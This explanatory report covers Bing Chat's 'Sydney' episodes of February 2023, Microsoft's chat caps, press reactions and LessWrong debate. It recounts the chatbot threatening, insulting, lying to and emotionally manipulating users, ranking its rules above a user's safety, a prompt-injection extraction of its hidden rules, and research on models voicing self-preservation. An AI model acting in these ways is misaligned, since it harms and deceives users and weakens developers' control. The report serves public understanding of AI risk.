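# Bing Chat's Sydney Episodes of February 2023 as an Early Warning About AI Risk

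## What did Bing Chat do in February 2023, and how did Microsoft respond?

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. It ran on a model from OpenAI, the company that had released ChatGPT ten weeks earlier, and it could search the web, summarise the results and hold a conversation about them. Within days, some of its first users were posting conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them, insisted on falsehoods or declared its love. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal codename for the chatbot, and people soon used that name for the hostile or lovelorn character in these conversations, which this report calls the Sydney episodes.

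Bing Chat could only search and write text, so it couldn't carry out its threats, and Microsoft had mostly stopped them within ten days of the launch. People have argued for much longer about what the threats meant. Some took them as an early warning about AI, while others thought people were overreacting to a program that imitates human writing.

### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) gives OpenAI's example of an unfinished sentence, "instead of turning left, she turned ___". To fill gaps like that across billions of sentences, a model has to learn grammar, many facts, and how different kinds of writing usually go. It learns these through training, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the predictions improve, and nobody programs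 them in by hand. Even the engineers who run the training can't tell what the numbers do just by looking at them.

The model produces a reply by predicting a piece of text, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. Each choice usually involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The model bases each prediction on the conversation so far, any instructions the company has placed at the top and, in Bing Chat's case, its web search results. The amount of text it can take in at once is limited by its context window. In February 2023, Bing Chat carried nothing over from one conversation to the next.

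A model that has only been through this first stage will continue almost any text in almost any direction, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People mark which of the model's answers are better, and further training makes similar answers more likely. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* compares this to teaching a dog to sit with treats. OpenAI had used RLHF on ChatGPT, which rarely insulted anyone. Outsiders could not tell how much RLHF Bing Chat had received, and this became one of the disputed causes of its behavior.

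A language model's persona is the character it presents in conversation. A model that has learned from novels, instruction manuals and quarrels on internet forums can write in the voice of any of them. RLHF and written instructions are two ways to make it keep to a single voice. Bing Chat had instructions to identify itself as "Bing Search", to keep the codename Sydney secret, and to give answers that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". In practice, users met at least two personas, Sydney and one that resembled a cheerful but rather unreliable librarian.

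AI researchers called the behaviour misalignment, a term with two senses. In the behavioural sense, a model is misaligned if it acts in ways its developers do not want. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used roughly this sense when he said that AI tools must "act in accordance with their users will and preferences", according to a New York Times report carried by the trade site SupplyChainBrain. In the goal sense, a model is misaligned if it pursues lasting aims that conflict with those of its developers or users. A search engine that calls its customers ugly is clearly misaligned in the behavioural sense. Calling it misaligned in the goal sense requires much more, namely some reason to think that one aim persists from conversation to conversation and steers the model even when nobody has raised the subject. Saying that Bing Chat "threatened" someone describes the text it produced and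 leaves open whether it had any such aim.

### The conversations, 7 to 16 February

Microsoft launched the new Bing as a preview on 7 February and described its model only as a "next-generation" OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT (Microsoft, 2023). The early complaints were about accuracy. In *Bing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reports that Dmitri Brereton checked the launch demonstration and found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in a summary of a clothing company's accounts.

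Bing Chat's instructions then leaked. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, told Bing Chat that he was a developer at OpenAI and asked it to print "the full Sydney document", and it did. This technique is called prompt injection, in which a user types text that leads the model to set its instructions aside. Other people extracted nearly the same document with other methods, and Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine (*These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*). Its spokeswoman said that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat experience (Microsoft had tested a prototype in India) and that the company was phasing the name out.

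On 12 February a Reddit user, Curious_Evolver, asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing Chat replied that the film had not come out yet, although it had been in cinemas since December. It first gave the date correctly, then insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn". At the end of the exchange, which Willison reproduces, Bing Chat demanded an apology or a change of subject and gave a clickable button for each.

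Two days later, von Hagen posted the reply he got when he asked Bing Chat for its honest opinion of him. The chatbot had searched the web, found his post about its rules and called him a potential threat. He had also asked whether protecting its rules or not harming him mattered more. It said the rules did, and added that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first".

That same evening, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) reports that he asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress. The chatbot responded with a series of wishes, such as "I want to be free", and some destructive fantasies, a few of which vanished from the screen. About an hour in, it offered to tell him a secret, then said that it was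 Sydney and was in love with him. It also told him that he did not love his spouse, and it returned to the subject even after helping him choose a garden rake.

Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, had his worst exchange with Bing Chat on 15 February, after asking about its past mistakes. O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?* reports that the chatbot denied the mistakes, compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s, and called him short and ugly with bad teeth. When the AP asked the chatbot for comment, it had no memory of earlier chats and wrote that it did not recall the conversation.

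On 16 February the philosopher Seth Lazar (2023) posted a screen recording in which Bing Chat wrote that it could blackmail, hack, expose and ruin him, before the message disappeared. Lazar wrote in the caption that Sydney had deleted its own threat. More likely, a safety filter removed it. Roose had run into the same filter two nights before, when it replaced some answers with a stock apology after they had appeared.

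Bing Chat also behaved oddly in many smaller ways. When a user pointed out that it could not remember an earlier chat, it wrote that this made it feel sad and scared. According to TIME, the chatbot told a journalist from The Verge, without offering evidence, that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams.

### How many people saw it, and how good the evidence is

Very few people could have had a conversation like these, so most who formed an opinion of Sydney based it on other people's conversations. Microsoft had a waiting list for the chatbot and at first let in "just a few thousand users", according to the report in SupplyChainBrain. Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023) put the number at more than a million people in 169 countries by 22 February, but by then the company had already restricted the chatbot.

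Those conversations reached the public mainly as screenshots and transcripts, which are easy to fake. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* warned that the paper could not independently verify the ones it described. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, could not be certain that every one was real either. He thought they were, because they shared the same odd failures and repetitive style, which a human forger would find hard to keep up. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, repeatedly failed to reproduce the stories with the same prompts until a follow-up to von Hagen's post worked. Failing to reproduce a conversation is weak evidence that it was forged, because the model's answers vary by chance and Microsoft was updating the product daily.

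The evidence for the main episodes is stronger than a typical screenshot. The New York Times printed Roose's conversation in full, O'Brien reported his own, and Lazar had a recording. Microsoft, which was best placed to know what its chatbot was writing, tried to explain the behaviour and did not deny it.

Nobody outside Microsoft could work out how often Bing Chat behaved this way, because people tend to post only their strange conversations. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the product, told NPR that these were "literally a handful of examples" among what had become a million testers. That seems too reassuring. Many of those testers probably asked about recipes and left, so the total is a poor guide to the odds for someone who argued with the chatbot or asked it about itself. Journalists from the AP, the Times and NPR all tried it that month, looking for trouble, and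 all quickly had strange experiences.

### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on chats

Microsoft gave its first public account on the night of 15 February, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Most of the post was cheerful, reporting that 71% of testers' ratings of the AI answers were a thumbs up. Further down, the company conceded that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model at times echoed the user's tone. Microsoft added that the tone problem took a lot of prompting and that most people would never run into it.

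Both reasons fit the way language models work. After fifteen questions, the instructions at the top are a small part of the text the model is continuing, and Willison suggested that they might even have dropped out of the context window. One would also expect a program that predicts text to echo its user's tone, since quarrels and flirtations in human writing tend to continue as they began.

But the account does not cover every case. O'Brien found that Bing Chat got defensive after only a handful of questions, and My Modern Met noted that the *Avatar* argument seemed to begin almost as soon as the chatbot had given a wrong answer. Curious_Evolver contradicted Bing Chat but stayed fairly polite, so the chatbot had little hostility to echo when it became abusive. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, admitted to Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love,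 but he defended the public test, saying such things were "impossible to discover in the lab". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that a chatbot that defamed people and could suggest harming others had worse problems than its tone.

Microsoft had given two reasons for the trouble, and it acted on the first, the length of chats. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it announced that from 17 February users would be limited to five turns per chat and fifty per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. After five turns, they had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft said the change would affect few people, because most found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of chats had fifty or more messages. It gave no figure for chats of fifteen questions, the length at which it had said the trouble began. Bing Chat also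 started to decline questions about itself, with a stock reply that it preferred not to continue.

The caps on chat length mostly worked, because they kept users out of the long conversations where Microsoft had seen the trouble, though they left the model itself unchanged. Some users complained loudly about losing long chats, and Microsoft soon began raising the limits. It first allowed six turns a chat and sixty a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and later, in steps, fifteen and 150, according to the same site's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. On 22 February, five days after imposing the caps, Microsoft put Bing Chat on phones and into Skype.

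On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model, and Mehdi announced in *Confirmed* that the new Bing was running on it. The testers who argued with Sydney had been talking to an early version of GPT-4, five weeks before its release. GeekWire observed that people had largely assumed that Bing used GPT-4, although O'Brien's report in February had described the technology as GPT-3.5, the generation behind ChatGPT.

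On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement (the extinction statement) saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

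## How did the episodes change what journalists wrote about AI?

In the first week after the launch, journalists mostly asked whether Bing Chat could take business from Google and how often it got facts wrong. After the Sydney episodes, they also wrote about how the chatbot treated its users. Several well-known technology writers publicly changed their minds within days, and a few began to discuss dangers that many readers had considered science fiction. It's harder to say how much the episodes influenced the rest of the press, because ChatGPT was already changing the coverage of AI and GPT-4 came out only four weeks later.

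### The writers who changed their minds

Roose's reversal got the most attention. In launch week he had written in *Bing (Yes, Bing) Just Made Search Interesting Again* that he was making Bing the default search engine on his desktop computer. He warned that people who fixated on the tool's mistakes risked missing "what's so amazing" about what it got right. On 16 February he wrote that he had changed his mind. He was still impressed, but also "deeply unsettled, even frightened", and he thought the chatbot was not ready for human contact. The next day the New York Times ran the story on its front page as "Bing's Chatbot Drew Me In and Creeped Me Out", a headline that the Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* later cited.

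Until then, Roose had thought the biggest problem with these systems was their factual errors. Now he worried more that they would learn to influence people and sometimes persuade them to do harm. He added, in half a sentence, that they might eventually carry out dangerous acts of their own, which is close to what AI safety researchers had in mind.

Roose's article was also much more cautious than its headline. He wrote that Sydney was not sentient, that he had deliberately pushed it, and that most people would never talk to it for two hours. A year earlier he had rolled his eyes at Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Roose knew that these models predict words, but he still lost sleep. O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter whom Bing Chat had compared to Hitler, reacted similarly. In NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying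 some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), he said that you could "sort of intellectualize the basics of how it works" and still come away deeply unsettled. Both men learned that the model could upset people who understood roughly how it worked, but they learned little about what was going on inside it. Their experiences are decent evidence for Roose's worry about influence but weak evidence for his worry about dangerous acts.

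Ben Thompson of Stratechery changed his mind as sharply, but he was more thrilled than frightened. A day after writing about Bing's wrong answers, and after two hours with Sydney, he decided that focusing on facts, as his own previous article had, was "missing the point". He called the session "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life". He also lost interest in the search engine and came to regard searching as "an irritant", because it tended to make the chatbot drop its Sydney persona. He wanted "Sydney unleashed", though he wasn't sure that people were ready for it. He expected Microsoft and Google to back away from such a product and some other company to sell it.

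Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* covered Roose's and Thompson's reactions together on 16 February, treating them as news in themselves. It noted that both men now saw Bing as less of a threat to Google. The pairing made them sound more alike than they were, since Roose wanted the chatbot kept away from people and Thompson wanted more of it.

Six weeks later, in Stratechery's *ChatGPT Gets a Computer* (2023), Thompson still called Sydney the most remarkable computing experience of his life. He also discussed an argument by Jeff Hawkins, an inventor who writes about the brain, that an intelligent machine has no goals of its own and that the real danger comes from the people who use it. Thompson replied, "we shall see!" He thought nobody could know how AI would turn out and that the right response was to push for a good outcome.

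Derek Thompson, who hosts the podcast Plain English, is the hardest of these writers to classify. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1* (2023), a blog round-up of that week's news, describes a "Derek", very probably Thompson, who had thought of AI as incredible, then as a machine for producing bullshit, then as a mix of the two, and now felt "utter terror". Thompson sounded calmer on his own show. In The Ringer on 21 February he called AI one of the most important stories of the decade and compared it to the discovery of an alien intelligence. He asked whether it wasn't fascinating, and then, "Isn't it kind of scary?" He and Roose then spent part of the interview enjoying the line "I have been a good Bing". He had become alarmed but was plainly still amused, and Mowshowitz's paraphrase may have exaggerated his terror.

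Billy Perrigo's article in TIME mattered because it put an argument from AI safety research in front of a general audience, though Perrigo did not announce any change in his own views. He linked Bing Chat's threats to the alignment problem, which gets more serious as AI systems get more capable. Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that Sydney was "a warning shot", an incident that does little harm itself but reveals a danger early enough for people to act. He expected systems of this type to become "existentially dangerous". Von Hagen, the student whom the chatbot had called a threat, said that people who had dismissed such warnings as science fiction were starting to notice because the technology was now in a consumer product. The article quoted no researcher who disagreed with Leahy, so readers did not learn that many experts rejected his alarming interpretation.

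### Three stories about the same chatbot

Most early news reports treated Bing Chat as a faulty product. On 14 February, Fortune's *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) described the *Avatar* argument and reported Microsoft's reply that a preview was bound to make mistakes. NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler* attributed the insults to a race to beat Google. Thurrott's *Liar*, on a site that follows Microsoft closely, called the week an "epic failure" and faulted the company for releasing the chatbot.

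Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) said that the model was stringing words together by probability and had no desires or emotions. It described the risk as commercial, because people who thought Bing was "unhinged" wouldn't trust it to answer questions. NPR called the episodes "cautionary tales" and asked whether Microsoft had tested the chatbot enough. On this view, longer testing and a slower release are the remedy, and a fairly ordinary one.

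The Washington Post also started with Bing Chat's behavior, but went on to broader risks. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, told the paper that companies were "using the public as subjects in an experiment". The article also quoted Dario Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, who said that a developer has to release a model to a million people before finding out some of what it can do. Amodei worried that someone might unknowingly build a model that was very good at cyberattacks, a risk that more testing of Bing Chat's manners would not reduce.

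A second group of writers described Bing Chat as manipulative. The Verge headlined one article *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar*. In a separate article, another writer at The Verge laughed out loud at one of the chatbot's replies but also thought the behaviour "a little dangerous", because Bing Chat answered basic criticism by trying to manipulate the critic's feelings. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, whom Willison quoted on 16 February, objected to giving "a superhuman liar the authority of a $1 trillion company". He also thought it was manipulative to let people believe that the chatbot had feelings.

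John Gruber's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), on the blog Daring Fireball, combines delight with worry. Gruber found Sydney as captivating as good science fiction and doubted that it had harmed anyone. But he thought Roose was "rightfully" unsettled, and pointed out that there was now a chatbot that tries to talk you into leaving your spouse. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt later retold Roose's conversation in The Atlantic, in *AI Is About to Make Social Media Much More Toxic*. Haidt's account is worrying whatever the chatbot wanted, if it wanted anything, because a message can influence its reader either way.

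The third story, in which Sydney was an early sign of AI that people can't control, appeared in TIME and otherwise mostly in opinion writing. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, argued in *I am Bing, and I am evil* that recent AIs "are not safe" and offered Microsoft's chatbot as the best proof. *Bing's chatbot is really scary* (2023), on the conservative opinion site Hot Air, called the chatbot "downright scary" and stressed that it was already connected to the internet. The author both laughed and got chills on reading the AP's report.

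The most careful version came some weeks later from another conservative outlet, The American Spectator. In *Bing's New AI Assistant Went Rogue*, Alex Petropoulos hoped that the episodes would become AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science. Petropoulos thought that Bing Chat was misaligned only in its behaviour and had no independent aims. That made it a nearly ideal early failure, because a chatbot can write outrageous things that everyone notices while doing very little damage. Petropoulos saw a hopeful sign in the alignment strategies that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published in the weeks since. But Petropoulos also wrote that their safety teams had already been developing those strategies, so the episodes can't be credited with much of that work.

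### The writers who objected

James Vincent answered Roose and Ben Thompson on 17 February, in The Verge's *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing*. Biologists use a mirror test to see whether an animal recognises its own reflection. Vincent argued that chatbots reflect human writing, including many stories about intelligent machines, and that the two columnists had mistaken the reflection for something alive. Both had denied that Sydney was sentient, but Vincent thought they wanted to believe it was. He pointed to Thompson's use of "she", and to the New York Times' original headline on the transcript, which said the chatbot "Reveals Its Feelings". The paper later dropped those words.

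Vincent was right about the headline, but his best evidence supports one of Roose's fears. He cited ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly repeated stock phrases and still won people over. Its designer, Joseph Weizenbaum, was astonished that such short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". If ELIZA could do that, it is reasonable to worry about a far more fluent program that declares its love, even if the program isn't sentient. Vincent partly conceded this, since he had felt some of the same pull himself, but he thought journalists shouldn't encourage it.

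Others were tired of the subject. VentureBeat's *No, I didn't test the new Bing AI chatbot last week* called the coverage a predictable wave of awe followed by meltdown. It quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had begged journalists to "please stop anthropomorphizing these systems". The columnist tried to comply but had already said "Poor Bing!" at home. The columnist had also covered what was billed as a major leap in AI governance that week, and noticed that the article got less traction than stories about the chatbot's declarations of love.

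Some critics blamed Roose. Skepchick's *What's ACTUALLY Scary about Bing's "Artificial Intelligence"* said that he had asked the chatbot to pretend to be evil and that it had obliged. That overstates his request, which was for it to describe its shadow self and be "as unfiltered as possible", but he did invite something dark. The novelist Mary Gaitskill, in a conversation with Bing Chat that UnHerd published, told it that some readers had found Roose the creepy one because he was pushy. Mowshowitz headed his account of the interview "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story", although he praised the paper for printing the whole transcript. This objection is strong for Roose's conversation but weak for the *Avatar* argument, where the user only wanted to know when a film was on.

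Mowshowitz also caught an error in Bloomberg's report that Sydney had described itself as having a split personality, with a shadow self called Venom. The shadow self came from Roose's conversation, and Venom came from one in which Ben Thompson had asked the chatbot to imagine an AI that was its opposite. Combining the two made the chatbot seem to have a much more stable hidden character than either conversation showed.

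Some coverage also suggested that the episodes were good for Microsoft. TheWrap's *The Wacky, Unhinged Bing Chatbot Is Still Good for Microsoft's Business* called the screenshots "great marketing" and reported that Bing's app had almost passed Google's in downloads one Saturday. A Microsoft employee told the site that having people write about Bing at all was a win.

### Did coverage of AI change as a whole?

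The episodes drew a lot of attention. Thurrott estimated that Bing had dominated the news for about ten days. Willison wrote in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023) that by 24 February his post collecting the strangest replies had drawn more than a million visitors and led to his first live television appearance.

Researchers have also measured a change in press coverage of AI, but they date it from ChatGPT. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov and colleagues (2024) compared news stories from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used software to identify the kinds of situation described in sentences about AI, then read for the narratives behind them. They found that coverage moved towards "a more cautious and even alarmist stance". The amount of coverage also grew so much that an ordinary reader became far more likely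 to come across alarming material, whatever its share of the total. The change in tone may not have been sudden, since they cite earlier work that found sentiment growing gradually more negative through the 2010s.

Other studies fill in parts of the picture:

- An analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes, found that only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI.
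- The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. Its authors found the reporting more critical than the usual charge of hype would suggest.
- A University of Nottingham blog post counted more than 2,000 English-language news items on AI and existential risk since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017.
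- *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage of AI's harms by type. In its North American sample, 50.9% of the coverage dealt with risks to society and 6.7% with existential risk. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the Sydney episodes, and the timing makes that hard to do. The Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage of ChatGPT really picked up in January and February 2023, when Microsoft put the technology into Bing, but BuzzFeed announced around the same time that it would use ChatGPT to produce content. A researcher trying to measure Sydney's own effect would have about four weeks, from Roose's column to the release of GPT-4, during a boom in AI stories of every kind. The Nottingham count shows that newspapers had already been writing about existential risk for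 years, so Sydney did not introduce them to it. The documented effect is limited to particular writers, some with very large audiences, who changed what they thought was worth worrying about and explained why.

### How journalists have looked back on it

The first retrospectives had appeared by March 2023, when the host of the Next Big Idea Club podcast introduced Roose by describing his conversation with Sydney and his trouble sleeping afterwards. The host also told listeners that Sydney was not sentient.

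The second story, about manipulation, has lasted among people who covered the episodes closely. When Edwards and Willison discussed Sydney again in 2024, they called it "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI". Two years after the launch, the technology writer and investor M.G. Siegler recalled in *Early Provocative AI Chatbots, Revisited* that "we were up in arms" over a chatbot that was also one of the world's first tastes of the technology behind ChatGPT.

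Critics of the coverage remember it as the start of a panic. Freethink uses the front-page headline about Roose being creeped out as an example of the press preferring bad news. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, places his column in a history of "technopanic" that draws on an essay called "2023: The Year of AI Panic". The headline deserves some of this criticism, but the column deserves less, because Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot hard and that few people would ever do the same.

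## What did AI safety researchers and writers conclude at the time?

AI safety researchers had warned for years that companies would release AI systems they couldn't fully control, and Bing Chat was a well-documented example. They disagreed about how much they could learn about more capable systems from Bing Chat's rudeness, and about whether the publicity would help or hurt their cause. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed the dangers of advanced AI long before ChatGPT. Some users there wanted Microsoft to switch the chatbot off, while others were mainly annoyed that anyone was surprised by its behavior.

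### Hubinger and the worry about larger models

Hubinger published *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* on 15 February, the day before Roose's column. It consists mostly of screenshots, and he kept adding examples until there were eleven. Not all began with a quarrel. One user only asked for a translation of a tweet about Bing Chat, after cutting out the part that mentioned the chatbot. The chatbot found the original online, refused to translate it and protested at length that it wasn't sick or violent.

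Hubinger's main conclusion was less alarming than his title sounds. He thought Microsoft and OpenAI had done a surprisingly bad job of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant. In the replies, he clarified that he meant "misaligned" in the behavioural sense. He thought Bing Chat's hostility mattered more than its made-up facts, because ChatGPT also made up facts but it was very hard to get it to threaten anyone.

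He didn't know the cause, but his "scary hypothesis" was that Bing Chat ran on a larger model than ChatGPT and that failures like these were harder to remove from larger models. Companies were improving their models largely by making them bigger, so if he was right, each generation would be harder to correct than the one before.

His evidence was *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 Anthropic study he had helped write. The researchers had language models write many test questions, such as whether an AI would mind being shut down, and then measured how models of different sizes answered. Before any RLHF, the two largest models chose answers favouring self-preservation about 60% of the time, while smaller ones stayed close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The largest model also agreed with the user's stated opinion about 75% of the time, which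 is known as sycophancy. More RLHF, which should have helped, made some of the worrying answers more common.

One user in the discussion soon overstated this result, citing it as evidence that larger models seek more power. Another pointed out that the finding was narrower, because the models had given these answers while playing an "Assistant" character, and other prompts or fine-tuning might have avoided the problem. The first user replied that Bing Chat was also playing an assistant, so the narrower finding was enough.

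That is a fair reply, but the larger gap is that the study measured only what models write when asked about their wishes. Mowshowitz noted that expressing a desire for resources or survival is very different from pursuing them, or from wanting anything at all. The study would also lead one to expect Bing Chat to flatter its users, but Bing Chat called them liars.

Bing Chat was a poor test of whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fails on larger models, because nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI knew how it had been trained. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, suggested that Microsoft had skipped RLHF altogether. One commenter found this somewhat reassuring, because if Branwen was right, Sydney's behavior was not evidence that RLHF fails on larger models.

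Someone in the same discussion proposed an experiment to test whether Bing Chat would act on its threats. The user would tell it that reading the name of a certain film actor would put the user's life in danger, then provoke it by bringing up prompt injection. A chatbot that really ranked its rules above a person's safety might write the name to harm the user. Another user tried this in about five conversations. In most of them, Bing Chat sounded annoyed and ended the chat, but it never wrote the name. This is a small sample, though most people arguing about what Sydney would do had less evidence.

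### A good moment for an alarm?

Mowshowitz thought that advanced AI would by default kill everyone, a far more pessimistic view than most AI researchers held. He still saw something hopeful in Bing Chat. His round-up describes two effects of ChatGPT and Bing. The very bad one was that they drew resources into AI and set companies racing each other, which he expected to bring dangerous systems sooner and leave less time to make them safe.

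The episodes were also "quite usefully freaking people" out. Mowshowitz had worried that AI systems would seem to do what people asked until they became capable enough to be dangerous, and that many of the plans for controlling them would stop working at that point. Bing Chat had failed early and publicly, while it was still weak. He wrote that Microsoft could have shut it down even if it had somehow begun hunting down its users. He therefore thought this could be "the perfect time for a fire alarm". In AI safety debates, a fire alarm is an event that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger many people already suspected.

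He was not at all sure it would work. He feared that companies would respond with "doomed precautions" that would hide later failures and convince everyone whose job depended on being convinced. He said it was "unclear" whether the new alarm was better than nobody having noticed AI at all.

Mowshowitz wanted the stock market to punish companies that release untested systems, but his own figures weren't encouraging. Microsoft's shares fell from a high of $272 on 14 February to $258 three days later, but were still up 11% for the month. Google had lost about 10% after a product demonstration that, by his account, contained fewer errors than Microsoft's. Investors seem to have worried more about Google falling behind than about a chatbot that threatened people. Mowshowitz also thought any regulation would probably miss the real problem. His firmest advice was that individuals should stop working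 on making AI more capable.

*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a LessWrong post from the same month, is much less guarded. Its author admitted that it was mostly speculation and chose to panic publicly, reasoning that someone with no status to lose might make panic more acceptable for others. The post argues that Bing Chat was far more intelligent than ChatGPT and had already reached human level. It also treats the chatbot's naive, emotional and rather childish personality as suspicious, arguing that Microsoft surely hadn't designed it and that it would be excellent cover for a manipulator because people lower their guard around children.

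The weakest part of this argument is the suggestion that the model had picked the character on purpose. One commenter replied that doing so would be a reason to think less of its intelligence. Careless fine-tuning was a simpler explanation. The author argued more convincingly that Microsoft's caps on chat length were a sign that the company had no better way to control its chatbot.

### Who changed their minds

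The clearest change of mind came from a reader of that post who had no technical background. This reader had vaguely expected AI to match or surpass humans around 2050, but shortened that estimate to within the decade after ChatGPT, and to within five years after Sydney. To the reader, progress after ChatGPT had felt like a sled ride reaching a steeper slope, and now it felt like going "off a cliff". The reader had also been sure that Microsoft would take the chatbot down within a day of its threat to von Hagen, and couldn't understand why the company hadn't.

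A more experienced commenter was confused by the alarm. They found Bing Chat "scary in expected ways", since it was about as capable as one would expect GPT-4 to be, and people had already shown how easily ChatGPT's safeguards broke. They argued that anyone who had predicted strange and frightening chatbots around this time shouldn't become more worried when one appeared. The commenter still took the risk seriously, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI within two or three years and a 50% chance within ten to fifteen.

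Another user objected that Bing Chat could have fallen short of the trend, so the fact that it hadn't was a small reason to expect the trend to continue. The sceptic accepted the logic but called the effect "borderline trivial". How much people should change their minds depends on what they expected beforehand, and the sceptic later conceded that newcomers could reasonably change theirs. The sceptic was frustrated with long-time followers of AI who acted as if they had learned something new. A third commenter said that the fire alarm had been going off for years, and that Bing was when "a whole bunch of people finally heard it".

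Some people had correctly judged what the technology could do but were surprised by what Microsoft released. Hoel wrote in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person* that he had known current AIs were capable of such behaviour, but hadn't expected Microsoft to release one that showed it so obviously. In his earlier essay, *I am Bing, and I am evil*, he conceded that the chatbot's average output was "quite banal", though when someone asked it for a short story on any subject, it wrote one in which Sydney goes rogue and disappears. One commenter on Hubinger's post had assumed that a firm selling mainly to businesses must have fixed the problem of made-up facts before launching, and now didn't know what to conclude, except to be more pessimistic in general.

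The fire-alarm post also failed to persuade some curious readers. A newcomer with some training in machine learning was 99% sure that no language model could become a worrying agent, because language models only predict the next words. The newcomer thought the post focused on Bing Chat's strange character and offered little evidence that it could do anything dangerous. The replies made a better case. One explained that a person could ask a passive model what an agent would do next, carry out the step, report the result and repeat, and that a simple script could automate the loop. The commenter later added a note about Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT, programs from the spring of 2023 that did roughly this with OpenAI's models. They weren't very competent, but they showed that predicting text and acting as an agent were less separate than the newcomer had assumed.

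### The first campaigns

By 16 February, a Change.org petition was calling for Bing Chat to be taken down. Marcus (2023) mentioned it in *The rise and fall of Microsoft's new Bing* while wondering how long the chatbot would last. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, its Twitter chatbot, after sixteen hours in 2016, and Meta's science model Galactica had lasted three days in November 2022.

People who agreed that AI was dangerous disagreed about the petition. Its critics on LessWrong argued that Bing Chat posed almost no immediate risk, that even a temporary shutdown would cost Microsoft a lot, and that the petition would look like crying wolf to the people they hoped to convince later. At least one signer withdrew after reading these arguments.

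One defender of the petition replied that the cost to Microsoft was exactly the problem. A company bears the cost of a shutdown at once, while a catastrophe is abstract and in the future, so the company will keep tinkering long after an outsider would have stopped. The commenter compared this to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had seen its seals behave oddly years before the fatal launch in 1986. Another defender thought the petition was useful even if it failed, because a failure would be evidence against the common assumption that the world will react once someone spots a real danger.

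A third reply was that risk accumulates across AI systems. In a long series of systems, each a little riskier than the last, catastrophe will probably come from one that looked fairly safe by itself, so the number to track is the total risk up to that point. In a simplified case where each of thirty systems has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 60%, although no single release looks reckless. This is a good argument for deciding in advance when to stop, but a weaker one for stopping Bing Chat, because the risk from Bing Chat itself was close to zero.

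An opposing petition on the same website, *Save Sydney AI* (2023), called Sydney a "child like weirdo who has trouble following instructions" and asked Microsoft to preserve a version of it for internet history. Its page shows 1,661 supporters. Neither petition seems to have influenced Microsoft, which kept Bing Chat online and restricted it.

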